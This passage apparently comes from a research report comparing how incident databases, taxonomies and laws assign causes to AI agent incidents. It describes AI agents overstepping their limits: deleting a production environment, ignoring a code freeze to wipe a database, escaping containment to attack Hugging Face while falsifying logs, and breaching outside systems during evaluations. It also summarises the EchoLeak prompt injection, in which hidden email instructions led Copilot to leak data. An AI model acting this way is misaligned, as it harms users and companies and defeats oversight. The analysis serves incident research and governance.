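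- the ability to search the training data with AI classifiers, for instance to see how often similar behaviour occurred during training.

For deeper investigations, METR would add ablation tests, in which the developer removes part of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. These tests are expensive, and only the developer can run them. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early investigations to establish the basic facts.

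Anthropic's agreement with METR on the four incidents covers part of this list. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks. It gives METR wide access to records, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and to employees, who may share confidential information. In July, Anthropic had also said it was discussing letting METR sample from the models.

Anthropic has published the record of the Mythos 5 incident, so anybody can read it and propose an edit, but few people can test one. The filters on Fable 5, Anthropic's generally available model, trigger within the first 7,000 tokens of the exercise's instructions. Re-running the record requires a version without those filters, which Anthropic provides only to selected partners.

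## The causal questions that incident databases and laws ask

Nobody will ever re-run most incidents involving AI agents. These incidents enter the public record when somebody fills in a report form, or when an editor, a researcher or a language model assigns them to categories in a taxonomy, which researchers call coding. Counts of these codes can only show how coders answered the question they were given, and that question differs greatly between the schemes' written rules. Only two of the main schemes include an explicit counterfactual test.

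### Would the harm have happened without the AI?

The AI Incident Database has the most explicit rule. Its *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to include an event only if an AI system was "implicated" in it. Editors decide this by asking whether "this specific harm" would probably have occurred "in substantially the same way" without the system's "action, output, omission, or delegated authority". This is a but-for test that allows for some uncertainty. The AI need not be the sole or dominant cause, and calling it implicated does not mean that its developer broke the law or that anyone has proved a defect.

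Because the test includes the words "delegated authority", an editor applying it to an agent imagines the agent without its permissions. Damage that the agent does through an over-broad role therefore counts as an AI incident. The guide's definition of an AI system has the same effect, because it includes the tools, data, operators and workflows around the model. Amazon could be right that its access controls were at fault, and the AI would still be implicated in the Kiro outage. An entry in the database therefore doesn't settle whether the agent's choice or its configuration did more to cause the harm.

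The database excludes events caused only by a failure of access controls, such as when a company's AI programme exposes employee data through conventional access controls and no AI component causes the exposure. The guide mentions an "unsafe permission structure" as a typical mechanism only for security incidents, in which an attacker exploits it. An agent that misuses a broad role without any attacker would come under "failure".

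In the guide's second version of the test, the editor asks whether the harm would have happened "without the AI system". This removes the whole system, whereas the first version changes only its action. The environment would have survived if Kiro had acted differently. If Kiro had not been there, somebody or something else would have had to do the repair, and the result would depend on that substitute, which the test does not name. Amazon's remark about "any developer tool" is irrelevant to the first version, but under the second it could justify removing the outage from the database if Amazon could show that the likely replacement would also have deleted the environment.

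The phrase "in substantially the same way" also leaves room for judgment. In the earlier example, an agent deletes an environment an hour before a scheduled job would have. An editor who considers an hour trivial would have to leave the agent out, although the NESS test counts its deletion as a cause. The attack on Hugging Face is easier to judge, even though removing any one of the roughly 700 agents would have changed little. An AI system can be a whole "arrangement", so an editor may treat all the agents as one system and ask what would have happened without it.

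The other explicit test comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University whose taxonomy the database also uses. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) requires a direct link between the harm and the AI's behaviour, such that "the harm would not have occurred without the behavior of the AI". The AI need not be the only cause, but being part of a system that caused harm is not enough.

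Two transport accidents illustrate the rule. In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi crashed into a wall because staff had failed to apply its brakes after a maintenance check. Hoffmann and Frase do not count this as AI harm, since nothing the AI did contributed to the crash. They do count the fatal collision between a self-driving Uber and a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, because the car's AI had trouble classifying jaywalkers as pedestrians and so recognised the victim late.

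CSET's instructions give annotators a weaker test. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, they should answer "yes", rather than "no" or "maybe", if there is a direct link between the technology's behaviour and a harm that "may not have occurred if the technology acted differently". The difference between "would not" and "may not" matters when an agent had several alternatives. If a restart would have saved an environment but another destructive command would not, the harm *may* not have occurred, and the annotator can answer "yes" without working out which the agent would have chosen. That suits people working from news reports, which rarely contain enough detail for the stricter question, but it makes a "yes" weak evidence that the AI made the difference.

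### Oversight and near misses

CSET's annotators also record how autonomously the system was operating. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* describes three levels, of which the first is the most autonomous:

- Level 1: the system operates with no human oversight at the time.
- Level 2: the system decides or acts, but a person is watching and can override it.
- Level 3: the system makes suggestions, and a person actively chooses whether to follow them.

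These levels measure autonomy in the approval sense. They would separate the possible histories of the Kiro outage quite well. The level is 3 if an engineer approved the deletion, and 2 or 1 if nobody had to approve it, depending on whether anyone was watching. But the levels don't show whether the agent chose something nobody had asked for, so a nightly clean-up script and a reckless agent could both be at level 1.

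How a scheme treats near misses determines whether safeguards appear in its records at all. Atherton and McGregor accept a near miss only if something independent of the system prevented the harm. An event qualifies if a robot behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, because then a built-in safeguard worked as designed. If an agent proposes to delete a live database and a required approval stops it, the event would probably not qualify either, because their guide counts operators and workflows as part of the system.

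This is a reasonable way to keep the database manageable, but it removes the cases in which the configuration stopped a bad choice. A researcher who wants to know how often approvals do this has to look elsewhere, most likely in companies' private logs.

### AI, human or other

Researchers at MIT built the scheme that comes closest to the public argument over Kiro, because it makes coders choose between an AI and a human. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, classify each risk by three factors:

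- **Entity**: "AI" if a decision or action by an AI system causes the risk, "human" if a decision or action by people causes it, and "other" if the cause is something else or is ambiguous.
- **Intent**: "intentional" if the risk is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, "unintentional" if it is an unexpected one, and "other" if the source does not make this clear.
- **Timing**: before deployment, after deployment, or "other".

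Each factor takes one value, so a coder can record only one entity. In the Kiro outage, an AI decided to delete the environment and people decided how much access it had. Both descriptions fit the written rule, which gives the coder no basis for choosing between them. A strict coder might choose "other" because the case is ambiguous. Most people would probably pick whichever cause stood out to them, and the influences on causal selection, such as which party seemed to have broken a rule, would affect their choice.

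The other two factors don't help much. Intent doesn't specify whose goal matters. Kiro may have expected to rebuild the environment without expecting a long outage, and the engineer may have expected neither. Timing separates problems in a model's training from problems in its use, but a customer's overly broad role and an agent's deletion both come after deployment.

The scheme is better suited to its original purpose of organising the literature on AI risk. Slattery and colleagues collected 1,612 risks from 65 earlier classifications and coded each as its source presented it, "without interpretation". The sources presented 41% of the risks as caused by AI and 39% as caused by humans, with 20% in the "other" category. These figures describe how people write about risks. If coders treat incident reports the same way, they will copy the reporter's choice of cause, and they will code Amazon's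 post differently from the Financial Times article.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* now applies the taxonomy to incidents too, using a language model to classify the raw reports in the AI Incident Database. Slattery and colleagues define the entity field by whose decision or action caused the risk, but the database's *List of taxonomies* defines it as the entity "responsible for the risk". A coder who reads "responsible" as "to blame" will tend to choose "human", because many people think that an AI cannot be to blame.

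### Lists of contributing factors

Other schemes let annotators record as many causes as they find. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, introduced one called Goals, Methods and Failures. Annotators record what the system was for, what technology it used and which technical failures led to the harm. They mark each label as "known" or "potential" and attach the passages that support it. In the first batch of 41 incidents, they found an average of 3.78 technical causes per incident. Slightly more than half of their labels were "potential".

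Public reports seldom contain technical details, so the annotators infer what probably went wrong from expert knowledge and earlier incidents in which a system had the same goal. This reasoning by analogy can suggest that a failure is of a familiar type, but it doesn't establish that the harm depended on that failure. A mistaken label on an early incident may also influence later labels.

The causes are also all technical. An access role that somebody made too broad has no obvious place among them, because it is not a failure of the model or its data. Pittaras and McGregor acknowledge that incidents usually have several kinds of cause and that safe design depends on organisations as well as technology. They plan to add other perspectives.

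Ezell and colleagues designed their framework for agents, and it covers configuration much better. Besides the contextual factors and cognitive errors already described, it includes system factors: training data and feedback, learning methods, the system prompt, and scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its tools. They divide cognitive errors into failures to notice something, to understand it, to choose a good action, and to carry out an action properly. An agent that deletes a live environment because it misjudges the best repair would have made the third kind of error.

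Their example is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported to Microsoft. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues find a factor of each kind. The scaffolding did not filter out the malicious input or block the harmful output, the attacker's email was in an inbox that Copilot could read, and Copilot either failed to recognise the instructions as malicious or complied despite recognising them. Public information does not show which error Copilot made.

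The framework produces hypotheses for an investigator to check, but has no rule for deciding whether the harm depended on a given factor. Its categories also split configuration, treating the system prompt as a system factor and the agent's tools and task as contextual factors. Ezell and colleagues accept such overlaps and advise analysts to use whichever category best helps them find a fix. A missing second approval is harder to place because the framework, unlike the aviation taxonomy that partly inspired it, has no separate levels for organisational influences and unsafe supervision.

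*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) proposes a report form that fills that gap. The reporter first describes what the system did without giving causal explanations, which should make it harder to present a judgment about the cause as fact. A separate field covers the deployment configuration, including the system's level of autonomy and its connections to outside tools. The reporter then ticks every suspected contributing factor from a list that includes model issues, deployment context, user behaviour, organisational context and gaps in governance or policy.

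On this form, a reporter could tick "model issue" for Kiro's choice, "deployment context" for the broad role and "organisational context" for the missing review. That would be a fairer record of the outage than a single code for "AI" or "human". But a tick means only that the reporter suspects a factor contributed, not that the harm depended on it, and the form has no specific question about what the agent had permission to do.

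*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) offers a neater way to record weaknesses that exist before an incident. It keeps separate records for incidents and vulnerabilities and links them, since one vulnerability may lead to several incidents and one incident may involve several vulnerabilities. If the same approach covered permissions, an over-broad role would have its own record, and an investigator could see every incident in which an agent had used it. But the taxonomy is for incidents that affect the security of an AI system, and Bieringer and colleagues are still adapting it to agents.

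### Acts against the user's intention

Unlike these schemes, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* singles out cases in which an agent chose to do something it knew its user did not want. It collects incidents in which agents took steps that were "clearly against the user's intention". Of its 44 entries, 18 come from METR's own tests of models' capabilities, 24 from public documents (mostly Anthropic's reports on its models), and two from companies that shared them anonymously.

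METR scores each case on overreach, which is how far the agent "knowingly" went beyond its intended scope, and on deception, which covers the steps it took to hide what it had done. In 25 cases the agent did some of both. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the agent. Within a tier, a language model gives higher overreach scores to acts that a person would have found harder to carry out. The substitution test also imagines a person in the agent's place, but to judge what that person would have been *likely* to do.

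METR's inclusion rule is based on the agent's choice and does not require harm, so its list involves no causal test in the usual sense. The rule also separates permission from authorisation, because an agent can overreach while using only access that it had. The Kiro outage would qualify only if Kiro knew that its user did not want the environment deleted. If Kiro believed that deletion was an acceptable repair, its choice was still a cause of the outage, but METR would not include the incident.

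METR excludes evaluations that researchers designed to elicit misbehaviour, which removes some of the strongest inducements to misbehave. It still includes cases with ordinary inducements, such as a task that the agent cannot complete honestly. A case's score therefore shows how serious the agent's conduct was, but not how much the task contributed to it.

### "Directly or indirectly leads to"

The OECD's definition of an AI incident is the broadest official one because it covers harm that the development, "use" or malfunction of an AI system leads to, "directly or indirectly". Giving an agent too much access is a way of using it, so under this definition an outage can be both "user error" and an AI incident, which Amazon treated as alternatives.

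The OECD does not define "leads to", but the words do not seem to require that the harm would otherwise have been avoided. In the scheduled-job case, the use of the agent led to the loss even though the job would have caused it anyway. This reading matches the NESS test rather than the but-for test. "Indirectly" allows several steps and other causes along the way, but the definition does not limit how remote a cause may be.

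According to Sidhu and colleagues, the OECD's proposed reporting framework is more specific. Reporters state whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and can choose more detailed categories such as overreliance, intentional misuse and human error.

The EU's AI Act uses the same phrase for a narrower set of events. A "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024) requires the provider of a high-risk system to report such an incident once it has established a causal link "or the reasonable likelihood of such a link". The report is generally due within 15 days after the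 provider learns of the incident, with shorter limits for deaths and for disruption of critical infrastructure.

The Act therefore relaxes the causal requirement in two ways. The word "indirectly" means an AI can be a cause even if other steps come between it and the harm. A provider must also report once there is a "reasonable likelihood" that the AI was a cause, even if it is not yet certain. This second rule is meant to alert the authorities while the evidence is fresh, rather than after a full investigation.

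Draft guidelines from the European Commission (2025) require the incident or malfunction to be "causal, or likely to be causal" for the harm. The law firm Latham & Watkins reads them as accepting an indirect link and gives the example of an AI system that provides an incorrect medical analysis. A doctor would normally make a decision after such an analysis and before any injury to the patient. If the incident is still reportable, an intervening human choice does not break the causal chain for reporting purposes.

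The draft defines a malfunction as a function that does not perform as intended, or a failure to reach the provider's stated performance. An agent that carries out an approved deletion may not have malfunctioned in this sense. But the law also covers an "incident", and the Commission does not treat the two as strictly distinct. Its examples include "unexpected system behaviour". A provider would therefore find it hard to escape the law's definition by arguing that the software worked as designed.

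The Commission's report template may be easier to evade. Sidhu and colleagues note that reporters answer the questions "What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?", and leave the definitive root causes for a final report. A provider that blamed a customer's access settings could answer "nothing" to the first question. The second refers to a single cause, so reporters may name only one, although the legal definition allows several.

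These rules would rarely apply to an outage like Amazon's. As Freshfields, another law firm, points out, the draft guidelines cover only high-risk systems, and a general coding agent would not normally count as one. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents.

### Harm and deception in California and New York

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". Sidhu and colleagues quote the law's definition, which covers four kinds of incident. Three involve actual harm: death or injury resulting from unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), harm from a catastrophic risk that comes about, and loss of control of a model "causing death or bodily injury". The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around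 the developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The law uses ordinary causal words, such as "results in" and "causing", for the first three. The US Supreme Court read the similar phrase "results from" as a but-for test in *Burrage*, but that case concerned a federal drug law, and California's courts could read their own statute differently. Either way, the AI need not be the only cause. The phrase "loss of control" covers both the AI's own choices and its configuration, since people can lose control of a model because it breaks out or because somebody forgot to contain it.

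The deception clause applies even without harm and is mainly about the model's own conduct. Like METR, it makes an exception for "an evaluation designed to elicit" the behaviour. This reflects the fact that an inducing condition can be strong enough to make a choice uninformative. The exception might not cover the agents that attacked Hugging Face, some of which falsified their logs, because OpenAI had designed that evaluation to measure hacking, not deception. But a developer would still have to judge whether the agents' conduct showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

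The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 had a broader clause about choice. It counted a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" as an incident if this provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. This was close to autonomy in the second sense, in which an agent chooses something nobody asked for. The final, amended text drops the clause and, as Sidhu and colleagues report, adopts California's definition instead.

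The change leaves a gap because the deception clause does not cover an agent that openly does something drastic and unrequested, and the other conditions cover it only if it causes death, injury or catastrophic harm. Regulators in both states will therefore learn little from these reports about how often agents exceed their instructions in less dramatic ways.

### Reporting without deciding the cause

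US road-safety rules initially avoid the problem by not requiring companies to determine what caused a crash before reporting it. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. The company must report even if it is convinced that the human driver or another car was at fault.

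This rule is much harder to evade than one that depends on the reporter's view of the cause. A company cannot leave out a crash by calling it user error or by pointing out that the system handed control back to the driver a few seconds before the impact. But the reports also include crashes in which the automation made no difference, such as when another driver hits a stationary car from behind, so counting them does not show how many crashes automation caused. Comparing the count with human driving also requires figures for the distance driven.

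A similar rule for AI agents might cover every serious outage of a system that an agent had changed in the previous day. If the Financial Times account is right, Amazon would have had to report the December outage whether or not it blamed the access controls. Investigators could apply the causal tests afterwards. But a fixed period would miss slow failures, such as a faulty change that does no damage until a backup is needed weeks later.

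### The rules side by side

In the table, "several" means that a scheme allows more than one cause, even if it does not ask for a full list.

| Scheme | Causal question | Implied test | Place for configuration | Causes allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database guide | Would this harm probably have happened in much the same way without the AI's action, output, omission or authority? | But-for; an unspecified substitution test in the "without the AI system" version | Part of the AI system | Several |
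| CSET harm taxonomy | Would the harm have happened without the AI's behaviour? | But-for, in a weaker form for annotators | Level of human oversight | Several |
| MIT causal taxonomy | Whose decision or action caused it? | None stated; the coder selects a cause | Only by coding the entity as "human" | One |
| Goals, Methods and Failures | Which technical failures are known or likely? | None; comparison with similar incidents | Technical design only | Several |
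| System, contextual and cognitive factors | Which factors could have led to the agent's failure? | None; hypotheses to investigate | Split between system and contextual factors | Several |
| Proposed report form | Which factors does the reporter suspect? | None | A field of its own, plus several of the listed factors | Several |
| AI security taxonomy | Which vulnerabilities lay behind the incident? | None stated | Separate records for vulnerabilities | Several |
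| METR's agent incidents | Did the agent take steps clearly against the user's intention? | None for harm; the rule concerns choice | The scope that people intended | Not applicable |
| OECD definition | Did the development, use or malfunction of AI lead to harm, directly or indirectly? | Not stated; NESS fits best | Part of "development" or "use" | Several |
| EU AI Act | Did an incident or malfunction lead to serious harm, directly or indirectly, or is a link reasonably likely? | Not stated; NESS fits best, with a low standard of evidence | Not specified | Several |
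| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Did the specified harm result, or did the model deceive its developer? | Probably but-for for harm; none for deception | Exception for evaluations designed to elicit deception | Several |
| US crash-reporting order | Was the system engaged in the 30 seconds before the crash? | None; timing only | None | Not applicable |

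## How different databases code the same incidents

Under MIT's scheme, a coder has to choose between an AI and a human even when both fit. This section compares the codes given to six real incidents to see which one coders chose. Four of the incidents involve AI agents: the Kiro outage, Replit's database deletion, the attack on Hugging Face and the intrusions during Anthropic's evaluations. The other two were car accidents, the fatal Uber collision in Arizona in 2018 and one in San Francisco in October 2023 in which a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and a Cruise robotaxi then dragged her 20 feet.

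The AI Incident Database displays MIT's codes, which a language model assigns, next to any that human annotators have added under the CSET or Goals, Methods and Failures schemes. The OECD's separate AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor relies on Event Registry, a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The monitor has no code for cause, but each entry's AI-generated rationale for calling the event an incident usually includes a cause. The OECD warns readers not to report these entries as its official views.

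### Six incidents, their codes and the tests

The AI Incident Database gives the Kiro outage four MIT codes: "AI" for entity, "unintentional" for intent, "post-deployment" for timing and "lack of capability or robustness" for type of risk. It gives the same codes to Replit's deletion (*Incident 1152*), the Uber crash (*Incident 4*) and the Cruise accident (*Incident 726*). A search by these codes therefore cannot separate Replit's agent, which ignored a code freeze, from the Cruise car, which dragged somebody a human driver had already hit.

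The attack on Hugging Face had no codes under any scheme in late November 2026, four months after OpenAI disclosed its role (*Incident 1604*). Anthropic's incidents with Opus 4.7 (*Incident 1627*) and the internal research model (*Incident 1629*) had none either. Of the six incidents, only the Uber crash also has codes from CSET and from Goals, Methods and Failures. Its page shows little more than the date from CSET's scheme and no values from the other.

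| Incident | Codes and wording | But-for causes | NESS causes | Substitution test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiro outage | MIT: AI. OECD monitor: malfunction | The deletion, the broad role and the missing review | The same | Not run; the result depends on the engineer's unpublished instruction |
| Replit deletion | MIT: AI. OECD monitor: malfunction and misuse | The agent's command and the shared database | The same | Not run; an engineer who knew of the freeze would probably have left the database alone |
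| Hugging Face attack | MIT: none. OECD monitor: malfunction and unauthorised use | The attackers' choices taken together, and the flaws in the isolation | Also most attackers' choices taken singly | Not run on the main model, which OpenAI deactivated |
| Anthropic's evaluations | MIT: none. OECD monitor: use (July), then malfunction due to misconfiguration (September) | The models' actions and the open connection | The same | Run with other Claude models; the result varied with the substitute and the incident |
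| Uber crash | MIT: AI. CSET: no causal code shown | The software's late recognition and the safety driver's inattention | The same | Not run; an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash |
| Cruise accident | MIT: AI | For the dragging, the robotaxi's movement and the first collision | The same | Not run; a driver who knew that someone was under the car would have stayed put |

In the Uber case, police said that the safety driver was streaming a television show until about the time of the crash, and that the crash was entirely avoidable. If either the software or the driver could have braked in time, the death depended on both failing to do so. In the Cruise case, the pedestrian would not have been dragged without the robotaxi, but the first impact would still have happened. The dragging also depended on the human driver who had put the pedestrian in the robotaxi's path.

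No database has a field for the substitution test, so the databases' codes cannot be used to check Amazon's remark that such incidents "can occur with any developer tool".

### Different questions

Some codes that look contradictory describe different aspects of an incident. Sidhu and colleagues divide the taxonomies into those that classify why an incident occurred, such as MIT's causal scheme and Goals, Methods and Failures, and those that classify what harm it did, such as CSET's scheme and MIT's list of risk domains. A "yes" from CSET and a "human" from MIT's causal scheme could therefore both be correct for the same incident.

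MIT's entity field is also narrower than its name suggests. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page defines it as the entity "presented as the main cause of the risk". Of the five reports in the Kiro entry, four (from The Verge, Engadget, Gizmodo and a developer's blog) present the AI as the cause, and the fifth is Amazon's denial. "AI" is therefore a defensible code, but it mostly records how the press described the outage. If the press had accepted Amazon's denial, the right code for the same outage would have been "human".

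The OECD's definition covers the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system. An event counts whichever of the three applies, and the monitor's wording varies between entries. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) gives the cause as a malfunction of Kiro, while OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) gives it as "malfunction and misuse". In a third deletion, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 wiped the production database and all backups of PocketOS, a rental-management platform, in nine seconds. The rationale for that entry refers to the agent's "autonomous decision" (OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026)). The three agents did much the same thing, but calling it a malfunction suggests a very different remedy from calling it a decision.

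The monitor's use of "direct" is no more informative. The definition allows indirect causes, yet the rationales for all these events describe the harm or its cause as direct. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) does too, although hundreds of agents, a message board and several security flaws came between the start of the test and the breach.

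An early version of CSET's scheme, which the AI Incident Database still shows for a collection of Tesla crashes, has a field for the nature of the technical problem. The annotators entered "Specification, Robustness". This coding has no place for a driver who ignored warnings, though some of the reports in the entry are about such drivers. OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Linked to Hundreds of Crashes and 17 Deaths* (2023) attributes the harm to the system's "malfunction or misuse", which leaves the cause open.

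### One answer where two fit

Kiro's deletion fits MIT's code "AI", but giving Kiro an over-broad role is arguably "improper use of AI systems", which MIT lists under "human". Both causes appear in the developer's blog post filed as the AI Incident Database's *Report 7563* (2026), which traces the outage to "an AI bot making a decision" and later calls the permissions Kiro inherited "the root cause". A coder who accepted both explanations would still have to choose one.

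The scheme has an "other" category for ambiguous cases. MIT's researchers put 20% of the risks they found in the literature in it, but the language model put only 8 of 988 incidents (0.8%) there. News reports may be clearer about causes than academic papers. But the reports on the Kiro outage were unclear and the model still coded it "AI", so it seems to use "other" too rarely.

*RiskNet* (2026), a large dataset of AI incidents from the news, gives each incident exactly one causal tag, made up of an entity (AI system or human), an intent and a timing. Each part has two possible values, so there are eight possible tags, and none of them can express that a permission and a choice were both necessary for the incident.

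The same problem affects the type of risk. MIT's category "Lack of capability or robustness" covers systems that perform unreliably, which fairly describes a car that recognises a pedestrian too late. Replit's agent, however, made its deletion despite repeated instructions to change nothing. That fits at least as well in MIT's category for AI systems that act in conflict with human goals, "especially the goals of designers or users".

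### Different facts, and mistakes

Coders also rely on whatever is public when they write an entry. The OECD monitor's 20 February entry on Kiro refers to "at least two outages", but Amazon denies that a second event affected AWS. In March, OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026) attributed several outages to inadequate review of AI-generated code. Amazon says only one of those outages involved an AI tool, and that it happened because an engineer followed the tool's bad advice. If Amazon is right, the March entry is wrong about both the number of outages involving AI and how AI contributed.

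Recorded dates can also be inaccurate. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, the early version of Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's system in January 2026. The AI Incident Database dates that incident to September, when Anthropic disclosed it. Anthropic withheld the exact dates of the first three incidents, so the editors use the day of disclosure instead and say so. A monthly plot of incidents will therefore show a jump in the summer of 2026 that partly reflects when companies searched their logs.

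A few codes look like plain errors. The Kiro entry lists AWS Cost Explorer among the implicated AI systems, though Cost Explorer is the service that went down. The Hugging Face entry does the same with Hugging Face's own infrastructure. The OECD monitor's first entry on Anthropic, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026), cites "direct harm to property" in its rationale but omits property from its list of harm types. Its second, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*, describes the AI's task as "event/anomaly detection", though the task was to break into a machine.

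That second entry also contains a mistake about cause. Its rationale is that the models' "malfunction (due to misconfiguration of test environments) directly caused" the access. This at least names both the models and the configuration, which MIT's entity field does not allow. But the open connection was an enabling condition that let the models' actions reach real companies. It didn't make the models malfunction. If anything in the set-up induced those actions, the better candidate is the prompt's false statement that there was no internet access, which the rationale omits.

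### Counting "AI-caused" incidents

The AI Incident Database's totals for MIT's codes cover 988 incidents. How many of them AI caused depends on the rule.

| Rule | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system was implicated (the editors' test for inclusion) | 988 | 100% |
| Reports present AI as the main cause | 699 | 71% |
| The same, and the outcome was unintentional | 271 to 560 | 27% to 57% |
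| The risk belongs to "AI system safety, failures, and limitations" | 261 | 26% |
| The AI pursued its own goals in conflict with human ones | 8 at most | under 1% |

The third row is a range because the database gives separate totals for entity and intent. With 699 incidents coded "AI" and 560 coded "unintentional", at least 271 (699 + 560 − 988) must be both, and at most 560 can be. The last row comes from subtracting the 253 incidents coded as a lack of capability or robustness from the 261 in that domain, which leaves 8 for the other four categories combined.

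The model coded 416 incidents as intentional but only 289 as caused by humans or "other", so it must have coded at least 127 as both "AI" and "intentional". In some of these, the system may have done what a person designed it to do. If so, the model coded the AI as the cause but based intent on people's goals rather than the AI's.

The count of human-caused incidents depends just as much on the method used. Four of the compared incidents have MIT codes, and all four list the entity as "AI", so none counts as human-caused. Under the but-for test, all four count as human-caused as well as AI-caused, because each also depended on something a person did or failed to do: the broad role, the shared database, the safety driver's inattention and the first collision.

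Any count of causes depends on what counts as one incident. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes Anthropic's July account of three incidents involving six runs, four of which affected the same organisation. The AI Incident Database split that disclosure into three entries, so a single Wired article appears under all three (*Report 7690*, 2026). The OECD monitor made one entry in July and another in September. It also has a single entry for at least 736 Tesla crashes, and the AI Incident Database has one for the attack on Hugging Face by about 700 agents.

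Incident counts can also miss causes that experts consider important. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares expert rankings of 20 security risks with their rankings in a large set of incidents. Experts ranked prompt injection first, but it ranked twelfth in the incidents. They ranked misinformation thirteenth, but it ranked second in the incidents. Agreement between the two rankings was 0.20 (90% interval −0.16 to 0.57), where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The experts may be wrong, but news reports probably undercount prompt injection, because outsiders may never see the injection that induced an incident, while anyone who reads a false answer can see it.

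### How often human coders agree

A count is of little use if two people applying the same rule would get different totals. To check, researchers have two coders label the same incidents independently and usually calculate Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of incidents on which two coders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Correcting for chance agreement matters a lot for MIT's entity field. Two coders who picked "AI", "human" and "other" at random, in the proportions found in the database, would agree on about 58% of incidents. If real coders agreed on 80%, kappa would be only about 0.52.

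There seems to be no published kappa for that field. The nearest evidence comes from engineers who classify failures of AI services. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), five engineers sorted 156 incidents by root cause into infrastructure, model configuration, inference engine (the software that runs the model) and operations. A second round of labelling on 31 incidents matched the first about 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.89 and a 95% interval from 0.75 to 1.00. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), two of the authors labelled root causes with an agreement of 0.930.

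These high figures show that people can code causes consistently, but both teams had advantages that the editors of a public database lack. They coded technical service failures whose causes no company was disputing in the press. They also discussed their disagreements and refined their categories before measuring the final result, and the second team adopted the best result from several rounds. Neither set of categories requires a coder to choose between a model's decision and a person's.

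Coders can also agree perfectly without coding the cause. In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), an engineer at Meta labelled 20 incidents without seeing the author's labels, and the two matched on all 20, for a kappa of 1.00. With a sample that small, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 14%. Two of the incidents involved legal advice or citations that a model had made up. The categories included both the mechanism (invention by the model) and the consequence (legal liability), and both coders chose the consequence. Anyone who later used the labels to count how often models invent things would miss these two incidents.

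Agreement is lower when coders may choose any number of labels. Bieringer and colleagues had three people tag five security incidents and measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of tags two coders share divided by the number that either used. The mean was 0.71. For comparison, two coders who each choose six tags and share five would score 5/7, or about 0.71. Unlike kappa, the index does not correct for chance agreement, and five incidents is a very small sample.

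The AI Incident Database could supply better evidence than any of this. For the Tesla crashes, it publishes one CSET annotator's codes separately from the final ones. The two sets match on the fields displayed, but those are only the date and a question about intangible harm, where people would hardly differ. It would be more useful to compare the two sets on CSET's question about whether the harm depended on the AI's behaviour.

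### A language model as coder

The MIT codes come from a tool that *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes as a proof of concept. For each incident, the tool makes two calls to a language model, the latest version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet at the time. In the first call, the model summarises the reports, identifies the harms and assigns the risk domain, entity, intent and timing. In the second, it rates the severity of each harm. The tool also stores a short justification for each decision, so a person can trace how a wrong code came about.

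Mylius's spot checks suggest that the tool's severity rating may be one or two points away from a human's for about 20% of incidents, and much further away for some. This is the only error rate given for the tool, and it shouldn't be applied to the coding of cause. A severity rating can be slightly off and still be useful, but coding the entity as "AI" where a person would have put "human" changes the recorded cause of the incident.

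The entity codes may be less reliable than the severity ratings. Mylius found that commentary in the news reports contributed to misclassifications, so the second call uses only structured information about the harms. The entity code comes from the first call, in which the model reads the reports with their commentary. For the Kiro outage, that would include headlines such as Gizmodo's, which calls the outage "AI-caused".

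The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports that the tool now covers 1,600 incidents but that "a systematic validation study has not yet been completed", and it asks readers to treat patterns in the data as indicative. According to the Initiative's *Incident View*, each record has a confidence rating that reflects the quality of the information and the model's confidence in its own analysis. A record can therefore have a high rating even if the model identified the wrong cause.

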